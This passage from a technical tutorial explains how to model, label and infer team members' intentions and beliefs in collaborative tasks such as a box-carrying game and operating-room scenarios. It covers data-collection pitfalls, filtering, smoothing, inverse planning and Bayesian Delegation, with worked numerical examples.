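| Fixed type per person | Lasting habits and preferences | Changes of mind during a run | Many recordings of the same people | Pedestrian in Orlov-Savko and colleagues |
| Fixed role | Who does which part of the job | Swapping parts during a run | Teams with settled positions but changing members | Predator game in Le and colleagues |
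| One plan shared by the team | Changes of plan that everyone makes together | Misaligned intentions | Teams that agree on each step or follow a leader | Wang and colleagues |
| Changing intention per member | Changes of mind and misaligned intentions | The reason for choosing a target | Finding where members' targets diverged | Seo and Unhelkar (2022) |
| Beliefs about the task | Reasonable actions based on a mistake | Mistakes about what a teammate wants | Limited views and procedures that people may misunderstand | Seo, Shah and colleagues |
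| Beliefs about teammates' intentions | Waiting, following and giving way | Mistakes about the task, unless added | Members who must predict each other | Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi |
| Learned strategy vector | Styles that nobody listed | A named target, unless someone interprets it | Prediction from large datasets | Methods reviewed by Seo and Unhelkar (2025) |

A modeller can combine several rows. For a coach in the box task, the natural starting point is an intention for each member that can change over time, because the coach has to detect when two members' targets differ. If Alice often waits for someone who is not coming, her belief about Rob's target is worth adding.

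### Beliefs about beliefs

Alice may have beliefs about Rob's beliefs as well as about his target. For example, she might think that Rob thinks she is going to the top-left box. These are *nested beliefs*, and the number of levels in a model can change its predictions.

Suppose Alice is heading for the top-left box and Rob for the bottom-left one. Each sees where the other is going, and both reconsider at the same moment. If each assumes the other's target is fixed, both switch and are still heading for different boxes, and they will keep swapping for as long as they reason this way. If Alice thinks one level further, she expects Rob to switch, so she stays on course and he joins her. This works only if Rob doesn't also think one level further. If he does, both stay on course and each waits for the other to turn.

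There is no natural last level, since Alice can always consider what Rob thinks about her latest thought. The number of possible hidden states also grows fast with each level. If each belief is a single guess, Alice's hidden state has 5 possible values when it contains only her target, 25 when it adds her guess about Rob's target, and 125 when it also adds her guess about his guess about hers. Real beliefs come in degrees, which makes the numbers larger. If Alice divides her belief about Rob's target among the five possibilities in steps of 10%, she can do so in 1,001 ways, which gives 5,005 combinations of target and belief. At the next level, she would need a probability for each of the 5,005 combinations that Rob might have.

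Modellers therefore limit how many levels of beliefs about other agents' beliefs they include. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, an agent at the lowest level has no beliefs about other agents' minds and treats their actions as noise in the environment.

A model that includes Alice's belief about Rob's target, but not her beliefs about what Rob believes, cannot explain her signals to him. If she walks in a wide curve to make her choice obvious to him, the model has to treat the curve as clumsiness or a change of target. It also cannot represent Alice's mistaken belief that Rob has understood her.

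Game theory offers another way to end the regress. An equilibrium model assumes that each member correctly expects how the others will behave and chooses the best response. It needs no further levels, but it cannot represent false expectations, which often cause the failures that an observer wants to find. Seo and Unhelkar reject the equilibrium assumption because observed teamwork is often not in equilibrium. Their models contain no explicit beliefs about teammates. If Alice tends to change her target when she thinks Rob is going elsewhere, the models capture this only as a pattern in her intention dynamics.

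### How fast the model grows

On the 7 × 7 grid that Seo and Unhelkar used in 2022, the box task has 38,988 observable states. With five intentions, each member has 38,988 × 5 = 194,940 combinations of state and intention. A policy written as a table needs a probability for each of the six actions in every combination, or 1,169,640 probabilities per member. Two members have 5 × 5 = 25 joint intentions, and in 20 of these their targets differ. A third member would raise the number of joint intentions to 125. If each member could also be a leader or a follower, the number of combinations per member would double to 389,880.

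Seo and Unhelkar collected 66 runs of this task from human participants working with an AI teammate. The runs averaged 68.1 steps, or about 4,500 steps in all. Even if every step had shown a different combination, the recordings would have covered only 2.3% of those possible for a participant. Each component added to x increases the number of possible combinations, so the same data covers a smaller share of them. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, but it still needs examples in which the added component makes a difference.

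Splitting x into separate factors can reduce the number of transition probabilities. Suppose Alice has five possible targets and three levels of workload. A single variable covering both has 15 values and needs a 15 × 15 transition table, with 225 entries, for each situation. If target and workload change independently, two tables with 25 and 9 entries are enough. The split doesn't shrink the policy, which can still differ for each of the 15 combinations. Orlov-Savko and colleagues simplify the learning problem further by having an expert supply the hidden factors and their dynamics, so the algorithm learns only the policy.

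### When the list of intentions is wrong

In their flood study, Seo and colleagues assume that the set of mental states is known and finite, which they say keeps the problem tractable. Seo and Unhelkar (2025) make the same assumption about subtasks. Either part of this assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

A finite list of intentions can be incomplete. Suppose Alice loses sight of Rob and walks to the middle of the floor to look for him. "Look for Rob" is not one of the five intentions. Her step towards the middle might have probability 0.1 under one of the five and 0.01 under each of the other four. If all five were equally likely beforehand, the model gives the best-fitting one a probability of 0.1 / 0.14, or 71%, although she is pursuing none of them. The modeller can add a sixth intention, "something else", under which each of the six possible actions has probability 1/6.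 If all six intentions were equally likely beforehand, "something else" gets 54% and the best-fitting of the original five drops to 33%. The observer can then see that the list may be incomplete, but still doesn't know what Alice is doing.

In other tasks, no finite list is complete. A rescuer searching open water could head for any point on it. Dividing the water into a 10 × 10 grid gives 100 possible targets, and two rescuers then have 10,000 possible joint intentions. Larger squares reduce these numbers but treat more destinations as the same target.

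Some methods need less advance knowledge. Unhelkar and Shah use Bayesian nonparametric priors, which let the number of hidden states grow with the data. Other methods infer goals that nobody listed in advance. Le and colleagues chose the number of soccer roles beforehand but did not name them. The learned roles were easy to interpret because they matched a common formation. When the states match no familiar pattern, someone has to study the behaviour under each one and decide what it means.

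### When the next intention depends on more than the last step

A fixed waiting time breaks the Markov assumption for intentions, as does giving way after being ignored three times. Suppose Alice waits beside the top-left box for exactly ten steps and then tries another, and nothing in her view changes while she waits. In a Markov model, her chance of leaving must be the same at every step. Setting that chance to 0.1 makes the average wait ten steps, but the individual waits are badly wrong. She would leave after one step 10% of the time and after exactly ten steps only 4% of the time, and 35% of the time she would still be there after ten steps.

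The fix is again to add a count to x, this time of the steps Alice has waited. With ten possible counts for each of the three boxes and none for the two drop-off points, Alice has 32 hidden states instead of 5. If Rob waits in the same way, the pair has 1,024 joint states instead of 25. A coach needs the count if it has to judge whether Rob will reach Alice before she gives up, but it may do well enough without the count if it only has to know which box she is waiting beside.

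## Recording demonstrations and labelling what people had in mind

Once the modeller has decided what x contains, someone has to record the team at work and find out what x was at each step in at least some of the runs. Recording is easy in a web version of the box task, because the program already tracks everyone's position and button presses. The team members usually have to supply the labels themselves, and how a researcher asks for them can affect both their answers and their behaviour.

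### What to record

A recording should include at least the task state and every member's action at each step. It should also include failed attempts. If Alice tries and fails to lift the top-left box alone, the task state stays the same, but the attempt is strong evidence of her target. If the members can talk, the researcher should record their speech too.

When team members can't see everything, the researcher also needs to know what each member could see at each step. A program can work this out afterwards if visibility follows a fixed rule, but in a real room the researcher has to plan in advance how to record it. If one member is an AI agent, its program can log its current target at every step, which gives exact labels for half of a two-member team. Each run also needs a record of who took part, which partner and layout they had, and how many runs they had already done.

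Even the states and actions are hard to record outside a browser. Seo, Shah and colleagues say that a coach in the operating room would benefit greatly from better detection of surgical tools and better tracking of people.

### Asking people while they work

For their 2022 data, Seo and Unhelkar recruited 33 people at Rice University and paired each with an AI teammate. Each person did four sessions of the box task and five of a clean-up task. The clean-up task replaces the heavy boxes with bags of rubbish that one person can carry, so teammates should choose different bags. The first two sessions of each task were practice. The remaining sessions gave two box runs and three clean-up runs per person, for totals of 66 and 99.

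The labels came from a destination-selection screen. It covered the floor plan with a translucent layer and switched off the action buttons, so that participants could only click on the place they were heading for. A red circle then marked that place. The screen appeared whenever five steps had passed since it was last shown, and whenever a box or bag changed state, such as when someone picked it up. Participants could also open it themselves with a "Select Destination" button.

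Participants reported a destination only when the screen appeared, so each step in between is labelled with the last destination they selected. On average, the screen appeared 14.9 times in the 68.1 steps of a box run, or about once every 4.6 steps. In the clean-up task, it appeared 9.7 times in 40.1 steps.

Carrying each reported intention forward until the next report causes errors when someone changes their mind between prompts. Suppose Alice reports the top-left box at step 10, switches to the bottom-left box at step 12 because Rob has turned away, and reports the switch at the next prompt, at step 15. The labels for steps 12, 13 and 14 are then wrong. If a change is equally likely at any of the five steps from one prompt to the next, each change she doesn't report on her own leaves two wrong labels on average. These are a small part of a run, but they fall where her intention changed.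 An algorithm learning how her intentions change would also link the switch to whatever happened around step 15 rather than to Rob turning away at step 12.

Seo, Han and colleagues used a similar screen in their 2025 study and added a way to correct such errors. Forty participants each worked with a robot teammate on the box task and the flood task, doing a tutorial and four runs of each, for a total of 160 runs per task. In the box task they reported which box they planned to pick up or drop next, and in the flood task which site they planned to approach next. The website encouraged them to update the report whenever their intention changed, and prompted them after five steps without an update. After each run they watched a replay of the team's actions and the destinations they had selected, and could correct any wrong labels with a "Fix Destination" button.

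The replay lets Alice correct the labels for steps 12 to 14, but by then she knows which box she lifted, and she may relabel an earlier step to match it even if she was heading somewhere else at the time. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* gives this risk as a reason for collecting reports during a task, since people may add, remove or alter thoughts when they recall them afterwards. Such errors are hard to tell from genuine corrections because both move labels towards the box that the person lifted later. A researcher should therefore keep both the original and the corrected labels, and check whether the conclusions depend on which set is used.

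Some labels are also more useful than others. Seo, Han and colleagues note that a person carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck, while a person with empty hands could be heading for any of the three boxes. Researchers can save effort by asking mostly about the moments when a person's hands are empty. Seo, Han and colleagues trained their model on only 30% of the labels and kept the rest for validation, because real projects can seldom label everything. Using fewer labels reduces accuracy somewhat, though the learning algorithm can also use unlabelled runs.

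### When a rule makes labels and actions agree

Both studies let participants pick up or put down an object only at the destination they had selected. This rule is useful because if Alice's last report is out of date, she has to correct it before she can lift the box in front of her. But labels and actions then agree partly because the rule requires it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels show what people had in mind.

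A run with three boxes needs at least three lifts and three drops, so the rule fixes the label on at least six of about 68 steps, or 9%. Its indirect effect may be larger, because it makes reporting a destination one of the game's controls. The instructions in the 2022 study told participants that they could finish faster by using their freedom to select a destination. Someone who thinks of the red circle as what unlocks a box may click on whichever box she has just reached, regardless of what she was aiming for on the way.

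The rule also removes a mistake that real teams make. In a warehouse, Alice could mean to fetch one box and absent-mindedly lift another. The website made this impossible, so its data contain no examples of it. If Alice later makes such a slip, a model trained on that data will tend to infer that she changed her mind. That would be a serious fault in an operating room, where a coach should catch errors such as picking up the wrong item.

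A simple check is to remove the restriction in some runs and count how often people pick up a box other than the one they last reported. If this happens in 10 lifts out of 100, 10% of the labels at lifts either are out of date or reflect a slip, and the replay can help tell which. Anyone testing an inference method on restricted data should report its accuracy separately for steps well before a lift, where the rule does not determine the answer.

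### Whether reporting an intention changes it

*Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* distinguishes two problems with asking people about their thoughts: *reactivity*, where the method of asking changes the thinking, and a lack of *veridicality*, where the report is incomplete or wrong.

The best evidence on reactivity comes from think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 such studies. On average, performance did not change when people only voiced the thoughts they already had, but it improved when researchers asked for something extra, such as an explanation. The effect may also depend on the task, according to the review.

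The destination screen falls between these two cases. If Alice has already decided on the top-left box, her click only records that decision. If she is walking left and hasn't yet chosen between two boxes, she has to choose one, because the screen has no "undecided" option. The data will then show a definite intention where there was none, and she may stick to that box because a red circle now marks it. The reassuring average from think-aloud studies therefore applies only to the reports she makes after she has decided.

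A report can also be incomplete. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of doctors making diagnoses, points out that people can describe only what they are paying attention to. If Alice drifts towards Rob out of habit, she may not be able to report it.

The screen also interrupts the task, and interruptions can themselves affect performance. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, had people learn a fixed sequence of five steps and sometimes interrupted them with an unrelated letter task. Four groups had between 24 and 214 interruptions each. The groups interrupted in 75% of the sequences resumed faster and more accurately than the group with the fewest interruptions. But the group with the most interruptions was slower than all the others on uninterrupted sequences. People seem to have prepared for interruptions,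 which slowed them down when none came.

A prompt every four or five steps may change how Alice works throughout the run, including at the steps without a prompt. Comparing prompted with unprompted steps in the same run would not show this change, so a researcher checking the effect of prompts needs to compare against whole runs without them.

The timing and length of an interruption also affect how disruptive it is. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which interruptions did less harm between subtasks than in the middle of one. In the paper's own experiment, 48 students did sequences of six short subtasks, and how hard it was to resume depended on where in the sequence the interruption came. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people lost their place at a rate of 0.223 after long interruptions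 and 0.068 after short ones.

This evidence suggests that a prompt in the middle of a walk would disrupt the work more than one just after a box reaches the truck. But Alice is choosing her next box just after one reaches the truck, so a prompt then is more likely to influence her choice.

A destination prompt, unlike a letter task, asks about the work itself. According to a leading theory of interruptions, which both groups of researchers discuss, a goal fades from memory while a person does something else and becomes stronger each time they retrieve it. If that holds here, asking Alice where she is going could make her keep her target for longer, because she has to retrieve it to answer. Suppose she normally keeps a target from one step to the next with probability 0.95, and prompts raise this to 0.97. Her average time on one target would rise from 20 steps to about 33. A coach trained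 on the prompted runs would then expect people working without prompts to keep their targets for longer than they do.

No one in these experiments had to report a target during joint work, so the size of the effect in the box task is unknown. A researcher can estimate it by having the same people do some runs with prompts and some without, in varying order, and comparing finishing times and how often people turn back on their way to a box.

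### Other sources of labels

When the work can't be stopped, researchers usually have trained people code a video of it. *Coding* means assigning each stretch of the recording to a category under written rules. For *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of people working with a robot that fetches medical items, five trained researchers reviewed the videos alongside the robot's logs. They followed a shared written protocol and marked where each trial began and ended and what kind of failure occurred. Each trial had only one coder, which saves time but makes it impossible to measure how well coders agree.

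The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders label 100 steps with one of three boxes and agree on 80. If both use the three labels equally often, they would agree on a third of the steps by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70. A high value shows that the coders apply the rules in the same way, but they may still both be wrong, for instance if both assume that Alice always wanted the box she ended up lifting.

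Video coding works best when the intention is visible. In *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (2026), ten people asked a robot at a tourist information desk for help with varying urgency. The researchers labelled 188 events of five types, including waiting for a turn, approaching to interrupt, and signalling a wish to speak, either calmly or urgently. People show these intentions with their bodies, but a coder watching Alice step left towards two boxes has no comparable signal and can only make the same inference as the algorithm.

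Speech can show more directly what people had in mind. *How to enrich team research in healthcare by considering five theoretical perspectives* uses a transcript of a six-person team during heart surgery, divided into grammatical units. When the surgeon asks "Can I have the clamp?", it is clear what he wants. Other lines, such as "Forty-eight", mean little to a coder who doesn't know the procedure. A transcript also contains only what people thought worth saying. For example, a trainee who wrongly believes that everyone agrees on the dose has no reason to mention it.

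Eye tracking records where a person is looking many times a second, without anyone having to ask them. But *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* stresses that gaze is indirect evidence of thought and needs other information to interpret it. For example, Alice may look at the top-left box because she is going there or because she wants to see whether Rob is going there.

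Questionnaires after the task can label lasting beliefs or preferences, such as whether Alice would rather lead or follow. For example, in *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016) set out to compare how members of surgical teams understood the order of tasks and who was responsible for each.

| Source | What it measures | Best suited to | Main risk |
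|---|---|---|---|
| Report during the task | The target a person selects when asked | Changing intentions | The question alters the choice |
| Correction during a replay | The target a person remembers | Repairing late reports | Hindsight |
| Expert coding of video | A coder's reading of visible behaviour | Roles, errors and open signals | Coders share a wrong assumption |
| Recorded speech | What people say to one another | Requests and spoken plans | Silence about what everyone takes for granted |
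| Gaze | Where a person looks | Supporting another source | One look fits several intentions |
| Questionnaire afterwards | General understanding and tastes | Lasting beliefs and preferences | Misses changes during the run |
| Log of an AI teammate | The value of a variable in its program | The AI member's target | None for the label itself, if the log is complete |

These sources can disagree without any of them being faulty. If Alice reports the top-left box while looking at the bottom-left one, she may be about to change her mind. A researcher who uses several of them should store each one separately, because a merged label hides these disagreements.

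### Labels from a simulator

In a simulation, nobody has to label the data by hand, and the labels are exactly right, because the program sets the hidden state first and generates the behaviour from it. Seo, Shah and colleagues produced their operating-room data this way, with no human participants. In the protamine scenario, the program gave the trainee the mistaken belief about the dose with probability 0.5. It then drew each person's action from a policy, drew the next task state, and repeated this until the team reached its goal or the patient reacted badly. The task state consisted of the phase of the operation, the percentage of the drug given, the number of tubes removed and the patient's condition.

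The researchers also had to set the risk of each mistake. A full dose harmed the patient with probability 0.8, and a small dose caused an allergic reaction with probability 0.01. Of the 155 runs in which the trainee misunderstood, 31 were near misses, in which the trainee gave the full dose without harming the patient.

The second scenario puts a nurse on a 5 × 5 grid, with spare sutures in a cabinet in the room and spare scalpels in a storage area next door. The team asked for an item in 271 of the 300 runs. The nurse's route reveals which item the nurse has in mind. The item the colleague wanted is harder to infer and depends on circumstances. For example, the request is more likely to have been for a scalpel if one has just fallen on the floor.

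Simulated data can show whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people behave as assumed. The algorithm could detect misunderstandings about protamine before the trainee gave the drug because the researchers had made simulated trainees who understood the procedure speak to the surgeon more often. If real trainees who are confident but wrong speak up just as often, the algorithm would lose this early warning. The simulated team members also never changed their minds during a run.

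Simulated teams can differ a good deal from human ones, even on a simple task. Seo and Unhelkar count a step of the box task as poorly coordinated if the two members have different targets. By their figures, 49% of steps in the simulated training data were poorly coordinated, compared with 17% in the data from human participants.

### Choosing which runs to record

Keeping only the runs that went well, as someone training a robot might, discards the data most useful for inferring intentions. If the 17% in the human data is a share of steps, as the definition implies, it comes to about 760 of some 4,500 steps. These have to cover all 20 ways in which two members' targets can differ, and dropping the slow runs would leave even fewer.

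Choosing runs by outcome also misrepresents what people believed. The 31 near misses make up a fifth of the misunderstandings in the protamine data. An analyst who examined only the runs that harmed the patient would miss them all, and one who treated every safe outcome as good teamwork would mislabel them.

Failures may be too rare to wait for, so researchers can create them. *RFM-HRI* built four types of failure into the robot's behaviour and also recorded successful trials. In the box task, a researcher could program Rob to head for a different box from Alice's in a set share of the runs.

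Partners and layouts should vary too, because this can separate explanations that fit equally well when they stay the same. If Rob always leads and Alice always follows, the recordings don't show what she would do if he waited for her.

Some layouts reveal much more about people's goals than others, and researchers can calculate how much before recruiting anyone. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, define a *critical decision point* as a state in which different goals call for different next actions. They score a state by adding up the distances between the action probabilities for every pair of goals. One suitable distance is *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the next action does not help distinguish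 between the two goals, to 1, when it always does so with certainty.

In the earlier example, Alice stands to the right of two boxes. She steps up or down with probability 0.5, depending on which box she wants, and left with probability 0.4 either way. If the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other four actions, at 0.025 each, the two sets of probabilities differ by 0.475 for both "up" and "down", so the distance is 0.475. If the boxes are instead on opposite sides of her, and she steps towards the one she wants with probability 0.9 and takes each other action with probability 0.02, the distance rises to 0.88. The distance is 0 if both boxes lie at the end of the same corridor and she walks the same way to either.

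Ghose and colleagues use these scores to let a robot steer people towards revealing states, and they assume that a person's goal stays the same throughout. The same calculation can help choose starting positions for recordings. But a study that used only revealing layouts would make inference look easier than it is in an ordinary workplace, so some runs should use layouts the team will actually encounter.

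### A checklist for a small study

1. Write down the possible intentions, including "undecided" and "something else", and try the list on two or three people who will not be in the study.
2. At every step, save the task state, each member's attempted action, what each member could see, anything said, the clock time and the AI teammate's current target.
3. Give everyone a tutorial and at least one practice run with the labelling screen, and leave practice runs out of the main analysis.
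4. Ask for a new report when an object changes hands and after about five steps without one, and add a button for reporting a change at once.
5. Save each report with its time and what triggered it, and mark which labels are only carried over from an earlier report.
6. In some runs, let people act at places they have not selected, and count the mismatches.
7. In some runs, switch off the prompts altogether, and compare how people behave.
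8. Replay each run soon after it ends, and keep the labels from before and after any corrections.
9. If coders label video, have two of them code a shared sample without consulting each other, and settle the rules before they code the rest.
10. Keep the failed and slow runs, and plan at least two kinds of partner and several layouts, some revealing and some ordinary.
11. Before training a model, set aside labelled runs that it will never see.

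## Inferring intentions and beliefs with a known behaviour model

An observer can use the recordings to estimate what each member intended and believed at each step. The calculation is easiest to follow when the observer already has a behaviour model. The model's probabilities are usually learned from data, but the inference works the same way whatever their source.

### Filtering: what Alice intends now

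*Filtering* estimates the current hidden state from everything observed so far. It repeats two operations at every step. The observer first predicts, by allowing for a change of intention since the last step. The observer then updates, by multiplying the predicted probability of each intention by the probability of the new action under that intention, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If b(x) is the probability of intention x after the last action, the probability of intention x′ after a new action a′ in state s′ is

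b′(x′) ∝ π(a′ | s′, x′) × Σₓ T(x′ | s, x, a, s′) b(x)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the sum runs over all the intentions the member might have had a step earlier.

Suppose Alice and Rob stand between a left box and a right box. Each pursues one of the boxes, moves towards it with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, and changes target between steps with probability 0.1. Both targets are equally likely at the start. Alice then moves left, left, right, right.

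Her first step left is four times as likely if she wants the left box as if she wants the right one, so the probability that she wants the left box rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Before her second step, the observer allows for a change of mind, which lowers the probability to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. She steps left again. Multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability of that step gives 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 for the left box and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for the right, so the probability that she wants the left box rises to 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.052) = 0.92. Her first step to the right lowers it only to 0.56, since the step could be a slip. Her second lowers it to 0.23.

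Rob moves left four times. The table shows the probability that each of them wants the left box and the probability that their targets differ.

| Step | Alice's move | Alice, before the move | Alice, after it | Rob, after moving left | Targets differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Left | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Right | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
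| 4 | Right | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The last figure is the sum of the probabilities of the two ways they can differ, which are 0.23 × 0.04 for Alice left and Rob right, and 0.77 × 0.96 for Alice right and Rob left.

Multiplying the two members' probabilities is correct only if their intentions are independent given the recording. If teammates tend to agree before they start, the observer has to filter over pairs of intentions. Suppose 90% of pairs begin with the same target, and at the first step Alice goes right while Rob goes left. The probability that their targets differ is only 0.19, compared with 0.68 if targets were independent, because it is more likely that one of them slipped. A coach that expects agreement therefore needs more evidence before it reports a mismatch.

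The assumed rate at which Alice changes her mind matters as much. If the observer assumes that she never does, two steps each way cancel out and the final probability is 0.50. With a 0.01 chance of change per step it is 0.45, and with 0.1 it is 0.23. With 0.5 it is 0.20, because earlier moves then carry no information. The observer will miss changes of mind if the assumed rate is too low, and mistake slips for changes of mind if it is too high.

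### Smoothing: what Alice intended then

An analyst with the complete recording can revise the filtered estimate for every step except the last by *smoothing*, which combines that estimate with the actions that came later. After Alice's third move, the only later action is her fourth, another step right. If she still wanted the left box at step 3, the probability of that fourth move was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, since she would have had to slip or change target. If she already wanted the right box, it was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Multiplying these by the filtered probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 gives 0.146 and 0.326. After normalising, the probability that she wanted the left box at step 3 falls from 0.56 to 0.31.

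In a longer recording, the analyst works backwards from the end, calculating at each step how probable all the later actions are under each intention. For Alice, the smoothed values are 0.77, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.23. Rob's third value rises to 0.98, and the probability that the two already had different targets at step 3 rises from 0.45 to 0.69. In a debriefing, an analyst could therefore date the mismatch to step 3, when a coach watching live would still have considered it slightly less likely than not.

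An analyst may also want the single most probable sequence of intentions, which the Viterbi algorithm finds. Here it is left, left, right, right, meaning that Alice changed her mind after the second step. This sequence has a probability of only 37%, so it is more likely to be wrong than right. The two sequences in which she never changed her mind have a combined probability of 41%.

### Inverse planning: where the probabilities come from

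The probability of 0.8 was an assumption. In a real task, the observer needs a probability for every action in every state under every intention, and a fixed rule such as "usually moves towards the target" breaks down as soon as there is a wall in the way. *Inverse planning* derives the probabilities from the assumption that people act more or less sensibly. The observer solves the task once for each candidate goal g. The solution gives a value Q_g(s, a) to each action, meaning how well someone with goal g can expect to do after taking action a in state s. A formula called a *softmax* then turns the values into probabilities:

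π(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

with the sum running over all the actions a′ open to the person. The number β says how reliably people pick the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best action almost every time.

Suppose the left box is three steps to Alice's left, she can only go left or right, and the value of an action is minus the number of steps she will need to reach the box. Going left first has a value of −3, and going right first has a value of −5 because she must come back. With β = 0.69, the softmax gives the step left a probability of 0.8, the figure used above. With β = 0.1 it would be 0.55, and with β = 2 it would be 0.98, so the more careful the observer assumes Alice is, the more strongly the same step indicates her target.

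With planning, the evidence from a step also depends on the route. If a wall blocks the direct way to the left box and the route there starts with a step to the right, that step has a probability of 0.8 under either target and doesn't help tell them apart. Unlike a fixed error rate, a planning model also makes larger mistakes less likely. At β = 0.69, a wrong turn that adds two steps has a probability of 0.2, while one that adds ten has a probability of about 0.001.

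There are often several good ways to reach the same goal. In their work on critical decision points, Ghose and colleagues give each goal a bank of policies and average over the bank to get the probability of an action. If Alice can pass above or below a pillar on her way to a box, and half of the policies go each way, then a step up does not count against that box as it would if the observer expected her only to pass below.

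*MindZero* (2026) credits inverse planning to Baker and colleagues, whose 2009 and 2017 papers dealt with a person acting alone. It says the method's main drawback is the amount of computation required, because every hypothesis about a person's mind needs its own round of planning, and outside small tasks there may be infinitely many hypotheses. A second weakness is that the method assumes people act sensibly, so a habit that serves no goal will still count as evidence for one.

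### Inferring a belief

The same method can infer beliefs, because people plan according to what they believe about the world. Suppose someone removes the top-left box while Alice is facing the other way, and she then walks to where it stood. The observer solves her task twice, once with the box in place and once without it, and finds that the walk has a probability of 0.8 if she believes the box is still there and 0.05 if she knows it is gone. Before she moved, the observer thought there was a 0.2 probability that she had missed the removal. The products are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the probability that her belief is outdated rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8.

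The prior of 0.2 depends on what Alice could see. If she was looking straight at the box when it was removed, the prior might be 0.01, and the same walk would raise the probability only to 0.14. The 0.05 is right only if Alice has no other reason to go that way. If a second box lies in the same direction, and even someone who knows the first is gone would walk that way with probability 0.4, the answer drops to 0.33. Alice could also walk that way because of a lasting preference for that side of the floor.

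The observer usually doesn't know the goal either and has to consider goals and beliefs together. With two possible targets and two possible beliefs, there are four combinations, and the observer works out a plan for each. Beliefs also change, often for reasons the observer can see. Once Alice has a clear view of the empty floor, the behaviour model should give her a high probability of correcting her belief. If she turns round then, the outdated belief explains both the walk and the turn, but if she carries on, she probably wanted something else all along.

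### Working out who is working with whom

When several people act at once, the best action for each depends on what the others are doing, so the observer cannot plan for them one at a time. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by inferring the team structure. The possible structures are built from two ways of planning. In *joint planning*, a person works out the best plan for the whole group, as if one mind controlled everybody in it, and carries out their own part. In *best response*, a person treats the others' policies as fixed and does what is best for themselves. Nesting the two gives structures such as "A is competing with B and C, who are working together". The observer starts with a probability for each structure, computes a softmax policy under each, and updates the probabilities after every move.

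Their test was a stag hunt on a grid, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare stays put and is worth 1 point. A stag runs from nearby hunters and is worth 20 points, but at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment to catch it, and they share the points. Suppose a hunter could catch a hare now but walks towards a stag instead. With β = 1, and counting only the immediate prize, a hunter working alone would choose the stag with probability 0.27, since a lone hunter can't catch it. A hunter working with another would choose it almost always. If an observer starts with even odds, seeing this step raises the probability that the hunter is cooperating to 0.79.

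Shum and colleagues designed nine scenes of three time steps each and showed them to 37 people a few moves at a time. In one experiment they asked who was cooperating with whom, and in another what would happen next. They report that the algorithm's inferences closely matched people's. The algorithm is therefore a good account of how observers read a scene, but observers can be wrong, so matching their judgments does not establish what a real hunter intended.

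In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) let the members of a team use such inferences themselves. Their programs cook in small grid kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. A recipe consists of subtasks, such as bringing a tomato to the knife, and two cooks can split the subtasks or share one. Each program keeps a probability for every *allocation*, a way of assigning the cooks to the currently possible subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four allocations. The probability of an allocation is proportional to its prior times the softmax probability of everything the cooks have done, given that allocation. The prior favours subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly, and the program resets the prior whenever a subtask ends or a new one becomes possible.

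Each program then acts on the most probable allocation. If that allocation puts the cooks on different subtasks, the program plans around the other cook's expected path. If they share a subtask, it plans for both and carries out its own half of the plan. When a program updates the probabilities, it ignores private information about its own target and uses only what an outside observer could see, so an observer could run the same calculation.

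Wang and colleagues compared this method, Bayesian Delegation, with versions that lacked one of its parts. Each run ended after 100 time steps if the dish was still unfinished.

| Method | Two cooks: average steps | Three cooks: average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, no learning from actions | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Learning from actions, uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 |
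| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignores the other cooks' subtasks | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Watching the partner saved fewer steps than the sensible prior did. With two cooks, watching saved 2.3 steps over a program that never learned from its partner's actions, but the standard errors of the two averages are 1.4 and 1.6, so the difference could be chance. With three cooks it saved 6.8 steps, which is clearer evidence of a benefit. The sensible prior saved about 15 steps with two cooks and 22 with three. Cooks running the same program already share an idea of what to do first, so there is little left to infer. Watching should matter more with an unfamiliar partner. Wang and colleagues report that Bayesian Delegation was also the best of their methods when paired with a different kind of program, and the best at predicting what human observers inferred about who was doing what.

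*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the range of hypotheses further. It treats an action as something two people do together, and infers from it what they want, what they believe about their physical and social surroundings, and what their relationship is. A language model supplies the situation-specific parts of the probabilistic model, which is then used for ordinary probabilistic inference.

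### Intentions at more than one level

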